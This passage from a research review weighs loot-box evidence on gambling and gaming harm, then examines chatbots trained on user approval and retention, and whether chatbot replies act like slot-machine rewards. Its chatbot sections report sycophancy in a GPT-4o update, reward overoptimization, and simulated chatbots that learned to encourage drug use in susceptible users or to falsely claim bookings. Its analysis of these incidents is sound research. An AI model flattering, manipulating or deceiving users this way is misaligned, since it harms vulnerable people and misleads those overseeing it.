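Results from adolescents are more mixed. In *The Mediating Role of Problematic Use of Loot Boxes*, González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues (2024) surveyed 542 Spanish players, nearly all male and about half of them under 18, who had all bought loot boxes and gambled online in the past year. Among the minors, problematic loot box use correlated at 0.41 with symptoms of online gambling disorder. They also found that gaming problems were linked to gambling problems only through problematic loot box use, and they describe loot boxes as a hinge between the two disorders. A single survey can't establish that gaming problems lead to loot box problems and then to gambling problems, because the same correlations would appear if the order were reversed.

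Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy spenders in digital games*, asked Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19 about everything they had bought in games over a year. Among the 103 spenders who had also gambled for money, total spending correlated at 0.32 with symptoms of gambling disorder, which is at least as strong as the pooled correlation for loot boxes alone. The total includes loot boxes, so the finding doesn't contradict Zendle and Cairns, but it is a reason to doubt that randomness alone explains the link between spending and gambling symptoms.

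Du and Wolfe surveyed 265 adolescent gacha players and found no significant link between spending and gambling problems in any of three statistical tests. This was a small high-school research project that recruited players through online forums, and very few of the players had gambling problems, so it could easily have missed a modest link. The interviews are still informative, because 13 of the 20 players described fellow players who discouraged spending or took pride in paying nothing. Siste and colleagues also mention a large survey in mainland China that found no significant link, and suggest that local conditions, such as how easily people can gamble, may affect the relationship.

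### Whether buyers go on to gamble

Following people over time better tests whether loot box spending comes before gambling. Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, surveyed young adults who did not currently gamble and contacted them again six months later. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have taken up gambling. Spending on direct purchases, where buyers know what they are getting, did not predict it.

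In *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) repeated the study with players aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia. They recruited through social media and had to discard 60% of the first survey's responses because of bots and careless answers. That left 83 people who did not gamble, of whom 54 answered again after six months. Seven of those 54 (about 13%) had started gambling.

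| Outcome six months later | Loot box spending | Direct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of gambling, for each doubling of spending | 1.31 times as high, not significant | 0.90 times as high, not significant |
| The same, using the first study's results as a starting point | 1.27 times as high, moderate evidence | 1.02 times as high, no sign of a link |
| Amount spent on gambling | Significantly higher | No significant link |

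The estimates in each column are adjusted for spending in the other. With only seven new gamblers, the ordinary test in the first row could detect only a very large effect. The second row comes from a Bayesian analysis, which starts from what the earlier study found and updates it with the new data. This is a legitimate way to combine the two, but the result depends heavily on the earlier study, so it can't count as independent confirmation. If the figure of 1.27 is right, someone who spends $80 a year on loot boxes has about twice the odds of starting to gamble as someone who spends $10.

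The comparison with direct purchases addresses the objection that some people simply spend more freely, but a taste for risk could still explain the link between loot boxes and gambling. Someone who enjoys games of chance might buy loot boxes first, because they come with a game that person already plays, and open a betting account later. The loot boxes would then predict the gambling without having caused it. "Starting" is also a loose term, since 35 of the 83 had gambled at some point before the study.

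There is good evidence that gamblers are drawn to loot boxes. In the British Columbia sample, people who already gambled had spent a median of $240 on them in the past year, 16 times the $15 spent by those who did not. For direct purchases the figures were $280 and $70, a fourfold difference. Brooks and Clark also found that, among people who did not use loot boxes, those with more distorted beliefs about gambling later spent more on them. Fullwood, Spicer and colleagues (2022) surveyed players for *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, and some said that one activity had led them to the other, mentioning thrill-seeking or coming to see gambling as normal. These accounts don't settle whether either activity causes the other, because people are not reliable judges of what caused their habits.

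Starting to gamble is also different from developing a gambling problem. Most people who place a bet never come to harm, and Palmer and colleagues did not measure gambling problems at follow-up. They do cite a study of Spanish adolescents in which involvement with loot boxes predicted both more online gambling and more symptoms of problem gambling six months later. A newer study, which Science Media Centre Spain reported in *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025), also found that young people who played games with gambling-like elements were more likely to gamble with real money afterwards. Those elements included prize wheels and simulated casino games as well as loot boxes, so loot boxes may account for only part of the result.

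Longitudinal studies are still scarce. Siste and colleagues count just 12, and one of those is the 20-minute experiment with the candy game. Two studies tested whether gaming problems predict later gambling problems and whether gambling problems predict later gaming problems, and they found only the first. Both measured problematic gaming in general, so they provide little evidence about loot boxes.

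The longitudinal results make it more likely that loot boxes lead some people to gamble, and they also show that some gamblers are drawn to loot boxes. They don't show how much of the link between the two would remain among people equally inclined to take risks.

### When a game stopped selling loot boxes

A change to the game *Heroes of the Storm* provided something closer to an experiment. Until 24 March 2019, players could buy loot boxes as well as specific costumes and other decorations. After that date, they could get loot boxes only by playing. Zendle (2019), in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, surveyed players just before the change and again about two months later. The final sample was 112 adults, whom he grouped by their scores on a gambling questionnaire.

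The 15 problem gamblers reported spending an average of $83.86 a month before the change and $48.46 afterwards, a fall of 42%. The 59 players with no gambling problems reported an average of $8.47 a month both times. Costumes were still on sale, and some problem gamblers may have moved their money to them, but on average not enough to make up the difference. This suggests that they weren't just overspending on whatever the game offered.

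This is the most direct evidence that loot boxes themselves draw money out of people with gambling problems, but it is fragile. The fall in average spending did not meet the strict threshold Zendle had set to allow for running several tests. The fall did meet it when he compared ranks, which is less sensitive to a few extreme spenders. The study had no comparison game without a rule change, so the problem gamblers might have been losing interest anyway, and the heaviest spenders have the most room to cut back. Nine players with moderate gambling risk spent more after the change, which shows how much small groups can fluctuate.

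The exclusions are a bigger worry. In the first survey, 91 people reported spending more in a single session than in the whole month, and Zendle sensibly removed them. But 58 of them had scored as problem gamblers, leaving only 15 problem gamblers in the final group. Careless answers can make someone look like both a problem gambler and a heavy spender, and it is hard to be confident that none of the remaining 15 answered carelessly. When he put people with impossible answers back in, the fall in spending was still statistically significant, but only at the ordinary threshold.

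Company records avoid the problem of unreliable answers. Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, analysed every action of 2.5 million players of a mobile puzzle game. In that game, 1.5% of players supplied 90% of the revenue. The study examined whether people opened loot boxes for the useful characters inside or for the opening itself. If they want the characters for their usefulness, players should open more boxes when a better character would most improve their chances of winning, and play more after getting one.

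Ordinary players behaved much like that, and usefulness made up almost 90% of the value they got from loot boxes. For the big spenders it made up only 3%. Once their collection was fairly strong, getting a rare character had little effect on their behavior, yet they kept opening boxes. Amano and Simonov attribute the other 97% to direct enjoyment of opening the boxes, which fits the comparison with gambling. But that 97% is all the value that usefulness doesn't explain, so it could include habit or the wish to complete a collection. The records also don't show whether any of these players had a gambling problem or regretted the expense.

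Amano and Simonov also used the model to simulate versions of the game in which the contents of the boxes varied more or less. Revenue and behaviour changed fairly little, while changing the difficulty of the game had a much larger effect. The simulations are based only on the tastes that players showed in the existing game, and a game with no randomness at all might attract different people. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a company can raise spending at will by making rewards less predictable.

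Loot boxes can be harmful even if the rival explanation is right. A product that mainly attracts people with gambling problems, and on which they spend more than they would on other items, can harm them financially without turning anyone into a gambler.

### Loot boxes and loss of control over play

Loot box spending is linked more closely to gaming problems than to gambling problems. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* reports an average correlation of 0.40 with problematic gaming. Among 199 adults, East and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 with symptoms of gaming disorder, compared with 0.22 with problem gambling. In Meschik and colleagues' Austrian survey, 14.1% of the heaviest spenders scored above the cut-off for gaming disorder, compared with 4.2% of the other spenders, though these figures cover purchases of every kind, not only loot boxes.

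Time spent playing could explain much of the link between loot box spending and symptoms of gaming disorder. Someone who plays 30 hours a week sees far more offers than someone who plays three, has more use for the items, and is also more likely to report symptoms. Loot boxes might add to the problem by giving players a reason to stay. A standard question about risky loot box use is whether people play longer than they intended in order to earn boxes, and answering yes comes close to describing impaired control. But the spending could equally result from a loss of control that began for other reasons.

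The most direct harm from loot boxes is financial. Palmer and colleagues point out that chasing losses and borrowing money look more like gambling disorder than like the poor sleep and social withdrawal typical of excessive gaming. A girl who plays for three hours a week and owes her friends €400 for loot boxes may need help without having gaming disorder, and people can game excessively without ever buying a loot box. Evidence of financial harm therefore doesn't show that loot boxes lead to excessive gaming, and there is very little evidence on that question beyond surveys taken at a single point in time. González-Cabrera and colleagues note that hardly any studies have followed loot box buyers to see whether their gaming gets worse. When *Heroes of the Storm* stopped selling loot boxes, Zendle asked players how much they spent, but not how long they played or whether they found it easier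 to stop.

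## Training chatbots on user approval and on retention

A game company chooses to put loot boxes in its game, but a chatbot can learn in training to flatter users or ask constant questions without anyone deciding that it should. A company training a chatbot on users' reactions can optimize for whether the user likes a single reply, how long the session lasts, or whether the user comes back on a later day.

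The three targets can favour different replies to the same request. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should send his sister this apology: "I'm sorry I shouted, but you started it."

| Target | What the company measures | A reply likely to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one reply | Whether he presses thumbs up | "That's honest and heartfelt. She's lucky to have you. Send it!" |
| Session length | How many more messages he writes | "One part of this could really backfire. Can you guess which?" |
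| Return on later days | Whether he opens the app tomorrow or next month | "Cut everything after 'shouted', then send it. Tell me tomorrow how she took it." |

The last reply gives the best advice, but training on whether users return would not reliably favour such replies. The man may come back because the advice worked, because the chatbot asked him to report back, or because his sister is still furious and he has nobody else to talk to.

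A training target is harder to learn from the less directly it is tied to a single reply. A thumbs-up rates one reply. Session length depends on every reply in the session and on outside interruptions. Whether a user returns next month depends on perhaps hundreds of replies, and also on exams, holidays and rival apps, so developers can hardly tell which replies made a difference.

### Chai's experiments with longer conversations

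Chai's companion chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these chats longer and bring more users back. The main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters released in 2021. The researchers trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland. They then labelled the replies in past chats automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user wrote again. A reward model learned to predict these labels, and the app showed users the highest-scoring of four candidate replies.

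This kind of selection can greatly change what users see. Suppose 20% of the candidate replies contain a hook, such as a secret that the character promises to reveal, and the reward model always scores replies with a hook above those without one. The user sees a reply without a hook only if all four candidates lack one:

chance of seeing a hook = 1 − 0.8^4 = 59%

With sixteen candidates, the chance would be 97%. Nobody has to write the hooks, or even know that the reward model favours them.

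Another flaw in the labels is that the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure. If a character helps an anxious user calm down, and the user then puts the phone away and falls asleep, that reply gets the same label as one that made someone quit in disgust. A stricter version of the rule, which worked slightly better, required at least two more messages from the user, so it marked the last two replies as failures.

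Irvine and colleagues compared the system with the same chatbot without a reward model, in A/B tests on groups of about 10,000 users or more. They report conversations up to 70% longer and, with the best labels, 30-day retention more than 30% higher. These gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain would make it 13. The paper has placeholders where a few figures should be, but random assignment and large groups make the main results fairly convincing.

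It would be easy to conclude that longer conversations brought people back. A month-long test of three reward models suggests otherwise:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, while the gap between the last two could be due to chance. Users who press the button for a different reply usually disliked the first one, so the second target is close to approval. A satisfying last reply also counts as a success under that target.

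Users gave the top rating, four stars, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted which replies would get four stars lengthened conversations by only about 1%, while models that predicted which would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9–10%. Irvine and colleagues infer that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

That finding makes it hard to apply the results to current chatbots. GPT-J was weak even by the standards of 2023, and selection may have helped mostly by removing nonsense. A modern chatbot produces less nonsense, which leaves less to gain from selection, but it is also better at writing a convincing hook. The experiments show that a company can lengthen conversations using only records of when users stopped writing, but they don't measure whether the longer conversations left anyone worse off.

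### Training on hearts and thumbs

Meta has tested a more direct method on its general assistant, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart that users can attach to a reply as a training signal. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

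In a live test, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. Users gave a heart to only about one reply in a thousand, so the larger increase was about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The training produced these gains by making the chatbot's general tone more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, and the safety score fell too. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the heart model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

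Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often, because users often give a heart as they leave and the reward model learned to associate hearts with farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% at the higher weight on the heart reward, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without it. One of them answered a greeting by saying the chat had been nice and wishing the user a wonderful day. Meta's hearts rewarded the end of a conversation, which Chai's labels penalized, so training on approval can shorten sessions. Han and colleagues regard the farewells as a fault that could reduce long-term engagement, but they did not report how the heart-trained versions affected session length or retention.

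OpenAI's problem with training on approval was much more public. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

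In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes involved more recent training data and the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the account contains no comparison of the update with and without the ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

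User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard test results were good and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release checked for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, although the A/B test largely measured whether the model pleased users, which it had partly been trained to do.

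During the episode, Fortune quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who suspected that flattering answers win when people compare two replies, but that people come to hate flattery when every reply contains it. Piper was guessing from outside the company, and OpenAI has not confirmed that side-by-side comparisons caused the problem, but its first explanation is consistent with the guess. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It did not specify whether it would measure that satisfaction by asking people weeks later if the chatbot had helped them or by counting who came back.

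### Users who reward harmful advice

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user approval alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with small chatbots that had already had safety training, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. They trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations from the updated chatbot, and repeated the process.

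They did this in four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged in all of them:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
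- Some users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation.
- On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of these users to 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

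Training on user approval can teach a chatbot to target susceptible users because doing so earns slightly more approval than treating everyone alike. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and 20 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets 20, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets all 1,000. Training can pick up this small extra reward if the conversation contains some clue to which kind of user is present. In the main experiment the clues were strong, because the background given to the chatbot described the susceptible users as, for example, gullible or over-dependent on it. Targeting also emerged when the researchers removed the explicit statement that these users were gullible.

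The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change. Chatbots also trained on the safety examples sometimes scored better than the original chatbot while still doing harm.

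The users in these experiments were simulated, and their instructions made some of them reward harmful replies, so the study can't estimate how many real users would do the same. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with risky decisions was unrealistic, and they used far weaker models than companies sell today. The experiments do show that a model trained on approval can learn to single out a small group of users for bad advice if those users reward it and reveal who they are. Good results for users as a whole could hide harm to a few, as could the average effect of owning a games console.

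No developer in this simulation told the chatbot to manipulate anyone. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain that training gives a system an incentive to change what a person feels, believes or wants if doing so would earn it more reward, although the system may never learn to act on that incentive. They expect longer time horizons to create more opportunities for this kind of influence. A single recommendation can't make someone addicted, but a recommendation system that optimizes over many steps could gradually change a person's habits.

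By that reasoning, training on retention could be riskier than training on approval of single replies. Williams and colleagues optimized over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. But the training was unstable at that length, so they interpret the result as a limit of their method. The prediction that longer horizons are more dangerous for chatbots therefore remains plausible but lacks experimental support.

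### Engagement as the goal

In 2026, two companies described systems they had explicitly optimized for engagement or retention. The larger system is Meta's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to raise "engagement breadth", which measures how regularly users were active during a test week, and "engagement depth", which measures how much the active users used the product in total. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

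Paid annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. Meta also drew on users' own behaviour, training models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. These predictions helped decide which sample replies the next version would learn to imitate. Chai had used a similar prediction to choose which reply to show, without changing the underlying chatbot. When a company trains on the selected replies, the chatbot itself can learn to produce the kinds of replies that the selection favours.

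Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often pressed thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, much as Meta AI's users gave hearts when leaving. Users also tended to ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer, so training directly on the predictions would have taught the chatbot to give long answers when it should have asked a question first.

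Even the annotators' judgements stopped being a good guide when Meta optimized too hard for them. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, but with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The twelfth version also used far more emoji. Meta now aims for about 60% in such comparisons and treats anything above 65% as a warning. A company can't keep raising engagement just by training harder on a prediction of it, because the chatbot eventually learns to write replies that the reward model overrates.

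The gains also did not all come from conversation. In one version, characters began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues consider the main reason breadth rose by a further 2.1%. Their quality checks cover unnecessary refusals, preachy language, formatting and staying in character, and separate checks cover safety. They list no measure of whether users slept less, felt lonelier or found it harder to stop. The tests provide strong evidence that this method raises engagement among real users, but none on whether the extra engagement helps or harms them.

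The other system is Ash, a chatbot for mental health support from the company Slingshot AI. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, optimized it for next-day retention by changing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation, rather than retraining the model. In each round, AI agents analysed recent conversations and proposed new instructions, which clinical experts reviewed. An A/B test of about 48 hours then compared up to three of the proposals with the current instructions. They kept the version with the highest next-day retention unless it did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy.

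Zhu and colleagues estimate that next-day retention rose by a total of 13.2% over eight rounds, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives 29.4%, which is too high because the candidate with the best result in a round has usually benefited partly from chance. In the last round, for example, the winner's measured gain was 6.5%, and its estimated true gain was 2.5%. The study did not keep any users on the original instructions throughout, so it could not measure the total directly.

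According to the published excerpts of the winning instructions, Ash should let the user decide how deep a conversation goes, give practical help when someone wants it, and drop a subject completely when asked. One of the two changes that were statistically convincing on their own favoured honesty over agreeableness. Optimizing for retention evidently doesn't have to make a chatbot clingy or flattering, at least when developers start with a mental health product and screen the candidate instructions.

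The sycophancy check excluded one candidate that had an acceptable retention result. The candidate was designed to make replies shorter, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% under the current instructions.

Zhu and colleagues chose retention over symptoms of depression because an app records retention automatically, while many users never complete questionnaires. They also cite a study in which heavier users of Ash improved more. People who feel better may be more willing to continue, which could explain part of that link. Zhu and colleagues accept that retention is only a stand-in for lasting benefit, which takes too long to appear for them to test after each change.

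### What companies have disclosed and what outsiders infer

The disclosures describe several ways of using people's behaviour, and they differ in how directly that behaviour shapes the chatbot:

| Product | Signal from users | What the company did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's characters | Writing again, not asking for a different reply | Chose which reply to show |
| Meta AI, test versions | Hearts | Rewarded the model directly |
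| ChatGPT, April 2025 update | Thumbs up and thumbs down | Added a direct reward alongside others, then withdrew the update |
| Meta's characters | Writing again within ten minutes, thumbs up | Helped choose replies for training |
| Ash | Returning the next day | Chose between sets of instructions |

None of these companies directly rewarded single replies based on whether users returned on later days. Han and colleagues say that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are, but they list retention among the signals they would like to explore. A company can also avoid this problem by choosing between whole versions, as Slingshot AI did.

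For the general assistants that most people use, the evidence is thinner and older. The accounts from Meta and OpenAI concern models first released in 2024, so they don't show how either company trains its current models. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI doesn't say whether return affects training or the choice between versions, although it checks patterns of use, among other things, in A/B tests.

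Han and colleagues' test shows that outsiders can't reliably infer how a chatbot was trained from how it behaves, though they often try. A chatbot that ends every reply by offering to do something else may not have been trained to prolong sessions. In the test, the version of Meta AI that asked the most follow-up questions was the one with no reward for user reactions. Its training had rewarded it for safety and for helpfulness as judged by paid annotators.

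## Whether a chatbot's unpredictable replies work as variable rewards

Whatever its training, a chatbot rarely gives the same reply twice. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One early pick can send the rest of the reply in a different direction. Some researchers think this makes chatbots habit-forming in much the way slot machines are. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

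1. Replies vary in ways the user can't predict.
2. Users experience some of the replies as rewards.
3. The uncertainty itself makes people use the chatbot more than they would if the replies were equally good but predictable.
4. The extra use harms some adolescents.

In *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), Shen and Yoon argue that a chatbot's unpredictable replies work as variable rewards. Iyer summarizes the paper in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025). Shen and Yoon examined the interfaces of Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika, and identified four features that, based on earlier addiction research, they suspected might contribute to addiction. First, replies vary, so one may please a user and the next disappoint. Second, five of the chatbots display replies word by word and two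 fade them in, which Shen and Yoon compare to the slot machine graphics that signal a possible win. Third, some companion chatbots, such as Character.AI's, start conversations themselves and notify the user by email. Fourth, many replies are agreeable or sympathetic.

Shen and Yoon inspected the chatbots' interfaces but did not measure how long people used the chatbots, how often they came back or how their brains responded. The study therefore offers reasons to suspect these features but no evidence that any of them increases use. Not all of the features support the slot-machine comparison. If a chatbot agrees with nearly everything a user writes, the agreement is a predictable reward, which might still encourage heavy use, but for a different reason.

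The variable-reward argument predates chatbots. *Internet Addiction*, a 2012 review, applied it to the internet as a whole, including email, texting and message boards. McCann, O'Brolchain and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, reviewed 86 works and found that the "slot machine effect" recurs in those that discuss addiction. Because the argument fits email as well as gambling, we can't use it alone to predict which products people will find hard to stop using.

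Most of the dispute is about whether uncertainty itself increases use. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025) cites animal experiments that suggest it can. In one, animals given amphetamine on a variable-ratio schedule sought the drug more than animals on a fixed one. In another, animals made riskier choices after receiving unpredictable rewards. But a chatbot's reply is very different from amphetamine, and the experiment with the candy-matching game found no such effect on risk-taking in people, though they received random rewards for only 20 minutes.

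### Four hard cases

Variation in wording is not enough to make a chatbot's reply a variable reward. If a pupil repeatedly asks which planet is the largest, the software picks its words at random, but the answer is Jupiter every time. The pupil gets what she expected, so the prediction error is zero.

Random word choice isn't necessary for replies to be unpredictable, either. Developers can set the software to pick the most probable word every time, so that the same message normally produces the same reply, but a user who writes something new each time still couldn't predict the reply. The argument depends on whether users can foresee how much they will value a reply, and the request affects that at least as much as the software does.

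Role play fits the argument much better, particularly when the app has a button for replacing a reply. Suppose a user writing a scene with a chatbot likes one reply in five well enough to keep it, and presses the button until he gets one. He sees five replies on average for each turn, but 13% of the time he needs ten or more. This is a variable-ratio schedule in the strict sense. In a scene of 30 turns he would go through about 150 replies.

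Even so, people who ask for a new reply may just want a better one. In a month-long test, Chai used a reward model to favour the kinds of replies that users did not ask to replace, and this raised retention. If people came back mainly for the search for a good reply, shortening that search should have lowered retention. The test doesn't rule out a smaller effect of uncertainty, because the reward model probably also improved the average reply, which could have outweighed any loss of suspense.

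An image generator can resemble a slot machine even more closely if each picture costs money. A request for "a fox in a red coat" leaves nearly everything else open, so the results vary a lot, and the user pays before seeing them. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tried five companion apps in November 2025 and found that image generation was often a paid feature. The pictures they got also seemed worse than the ones the apps displayed, and one had a badly formed hand. But someone who needs one picture for a birthday card will stop once they have a good one, whereas a win on a slot machine gives the player money for the next spin. The comparison is closer for a user who is collecting pictures of a favourite character and has no natural point to stop.

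In the last case, a companion app sells random draws, which are themselves a gambling-like product, so no comparison is needed. Rauh and colleagues found this in Linky, where users can spend the app's currency to draw cards of varying rarity. Linky also has a game centre with slot-machine games. The researchers studied five apps, chosen for their large numbers of users, and report random draws only for Linky, not for Replika, Nomi, Paradot or HiWaifu. Skywork AI's *Linky AI*, the app's listing in Apple's App Store, confirms that it contains loot boxes, gives an age rating of 18+ and offers packs of coins for between £0.99 and £49.99.

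Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, is another example. KrASIA reports that its users can pay for a gacha system that supplies companion "cards", and a product manager at another technology company told the outlet that Talkie was really a companion game, not an AI app. A loot box label shows that an app contains random purchases, but not what the user can win or whether the draws have anything to do with the chatbot. Subsup's *Talkie Lab*, the App Store listing for a sister app, has the same label, although it describes a set of tools for producing text, images and sound.

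The loot box research applies fairly directly to Linky and Talkie, whose users buy random items much as players do in games. It gives particular reason for concern about users with gambling problems. It provides little evidence about the conversations in the same apps, and a company could remove the draws without changing the chatbot's replies.

### Why training may make replies more predictable

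Training on user approval tends to undermine the comparison with slot machines, because it makes disappointing replies rarer. To see how, let a reply the user likes be worth 10 points and any other reply nothing. If p is the share of replies the user likes, then:

average value = 10 × p

standard deviation = 10 × √(p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation measures how far the value of a reply typically lies from the average.

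| Replies the user likes | Average value | Standard deviation | Average number of tries to get a liked reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2.2 | 1.05 |

Improving a very poor chatbot makes its replies less predictable until half of them are good, after which further improvement makes them more predictable. When 20% of replies are good, a user who has learned what to expect has a prediction error of +8 after a good reply and −2 after a bad one. At 95%, the errors are +0.5 and −9.5, so the only large surprises left are occasional bad replies. A slot machine has the opposite pattern, with many small losses and a few large wins.

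This suggests that the slot-machine argument fit the weak chatbots of a few years ago better than current ones, at least for ordinary requests. Users may ask for harder things as chatbots improve, which would bring back some of the uncertainty. A novelist who once wanted a readable paragraph may now want one that sounds exactly like her narrator, and may like only one attempt in five.

A chatbot that nearly always pleases is closer to a continuous reward schedule than to a slot machine, which pays out only occasionally. A continuous schedule can sustain heavy use while the rewards last. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed themes in users' reports of their own chatbot addiction and tied dependence to getting exactly what one wants with very little effort. If that description is right, some people struggle to stop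 because the reward is so reliable, and making replies more predictable would not help them.

Training on long-run retention might favour less consistent replies. A companion character might be affectionate on most evenings and distant on a few. Users would rate the distant replies poorly, so training on approval would make them rarer. But a girl who gets a cold reply on Monday might open the app on Tuesday to find out whether the character still likes her. Training on return visits would then reward Monday's conversation, and the system could learn to be cold now and then without anyone having planned it.

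The claim that training on retention would produce intermittent affection is partly circular as a defence of the slot-machine argument. Training would have that effect only if intermittent affection brought more people back than steady affection did, which is the point in dispute. The few published results on retention lean the other way. Chai and Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, both raised retention with replies that followed users' wishes more closely, though neither reported testing whether uneven replies would have done better. Developers would also struggle to discover intermittent affection by scoring single replies, because its supposed benefit appears only over days. They might find it by accident if they compared whole versions of a character and kept whichever had the higher retention.

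### What people do when likes are unpredictable

The nearest behavioural evidence comes from social media, where the number of likes a post receives is a variable reward. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. They adapted a model that explains how fast a rat presses a lever for food. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means going without the likes that a new post would have earned. In a simplified version, with t as the number of days between posts:

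cost = C / t + R × t

The best gap between posts, in days, is t = √(C / R), where C reflects how much effort posting takes and R is the average reward per day. If C is 4 and R is 1, the best gap is two days. If R rises to 4, it falls to one day.

The data fitted this idea reasonably well. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the full model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes made no difference. When people's average reward was high, they waited about 18% less time (roughly eight hours) before posting again. On the forums, they waited 8–18% less.

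Lindström and colleagues conclude that there is some truth to the popular picture of social media as a Skinner box. But their formula for the time between posts includes only the average reward. Suppose one user gets 20 likes for every post, and another has an equal chance of getting none or 40. Their average is the same, so the formula predicts the same time between posts for both. Unpredictable likes would make the second user's estimate of the average fluctuate, but the formula includes no bonus for the uncertainty itself.

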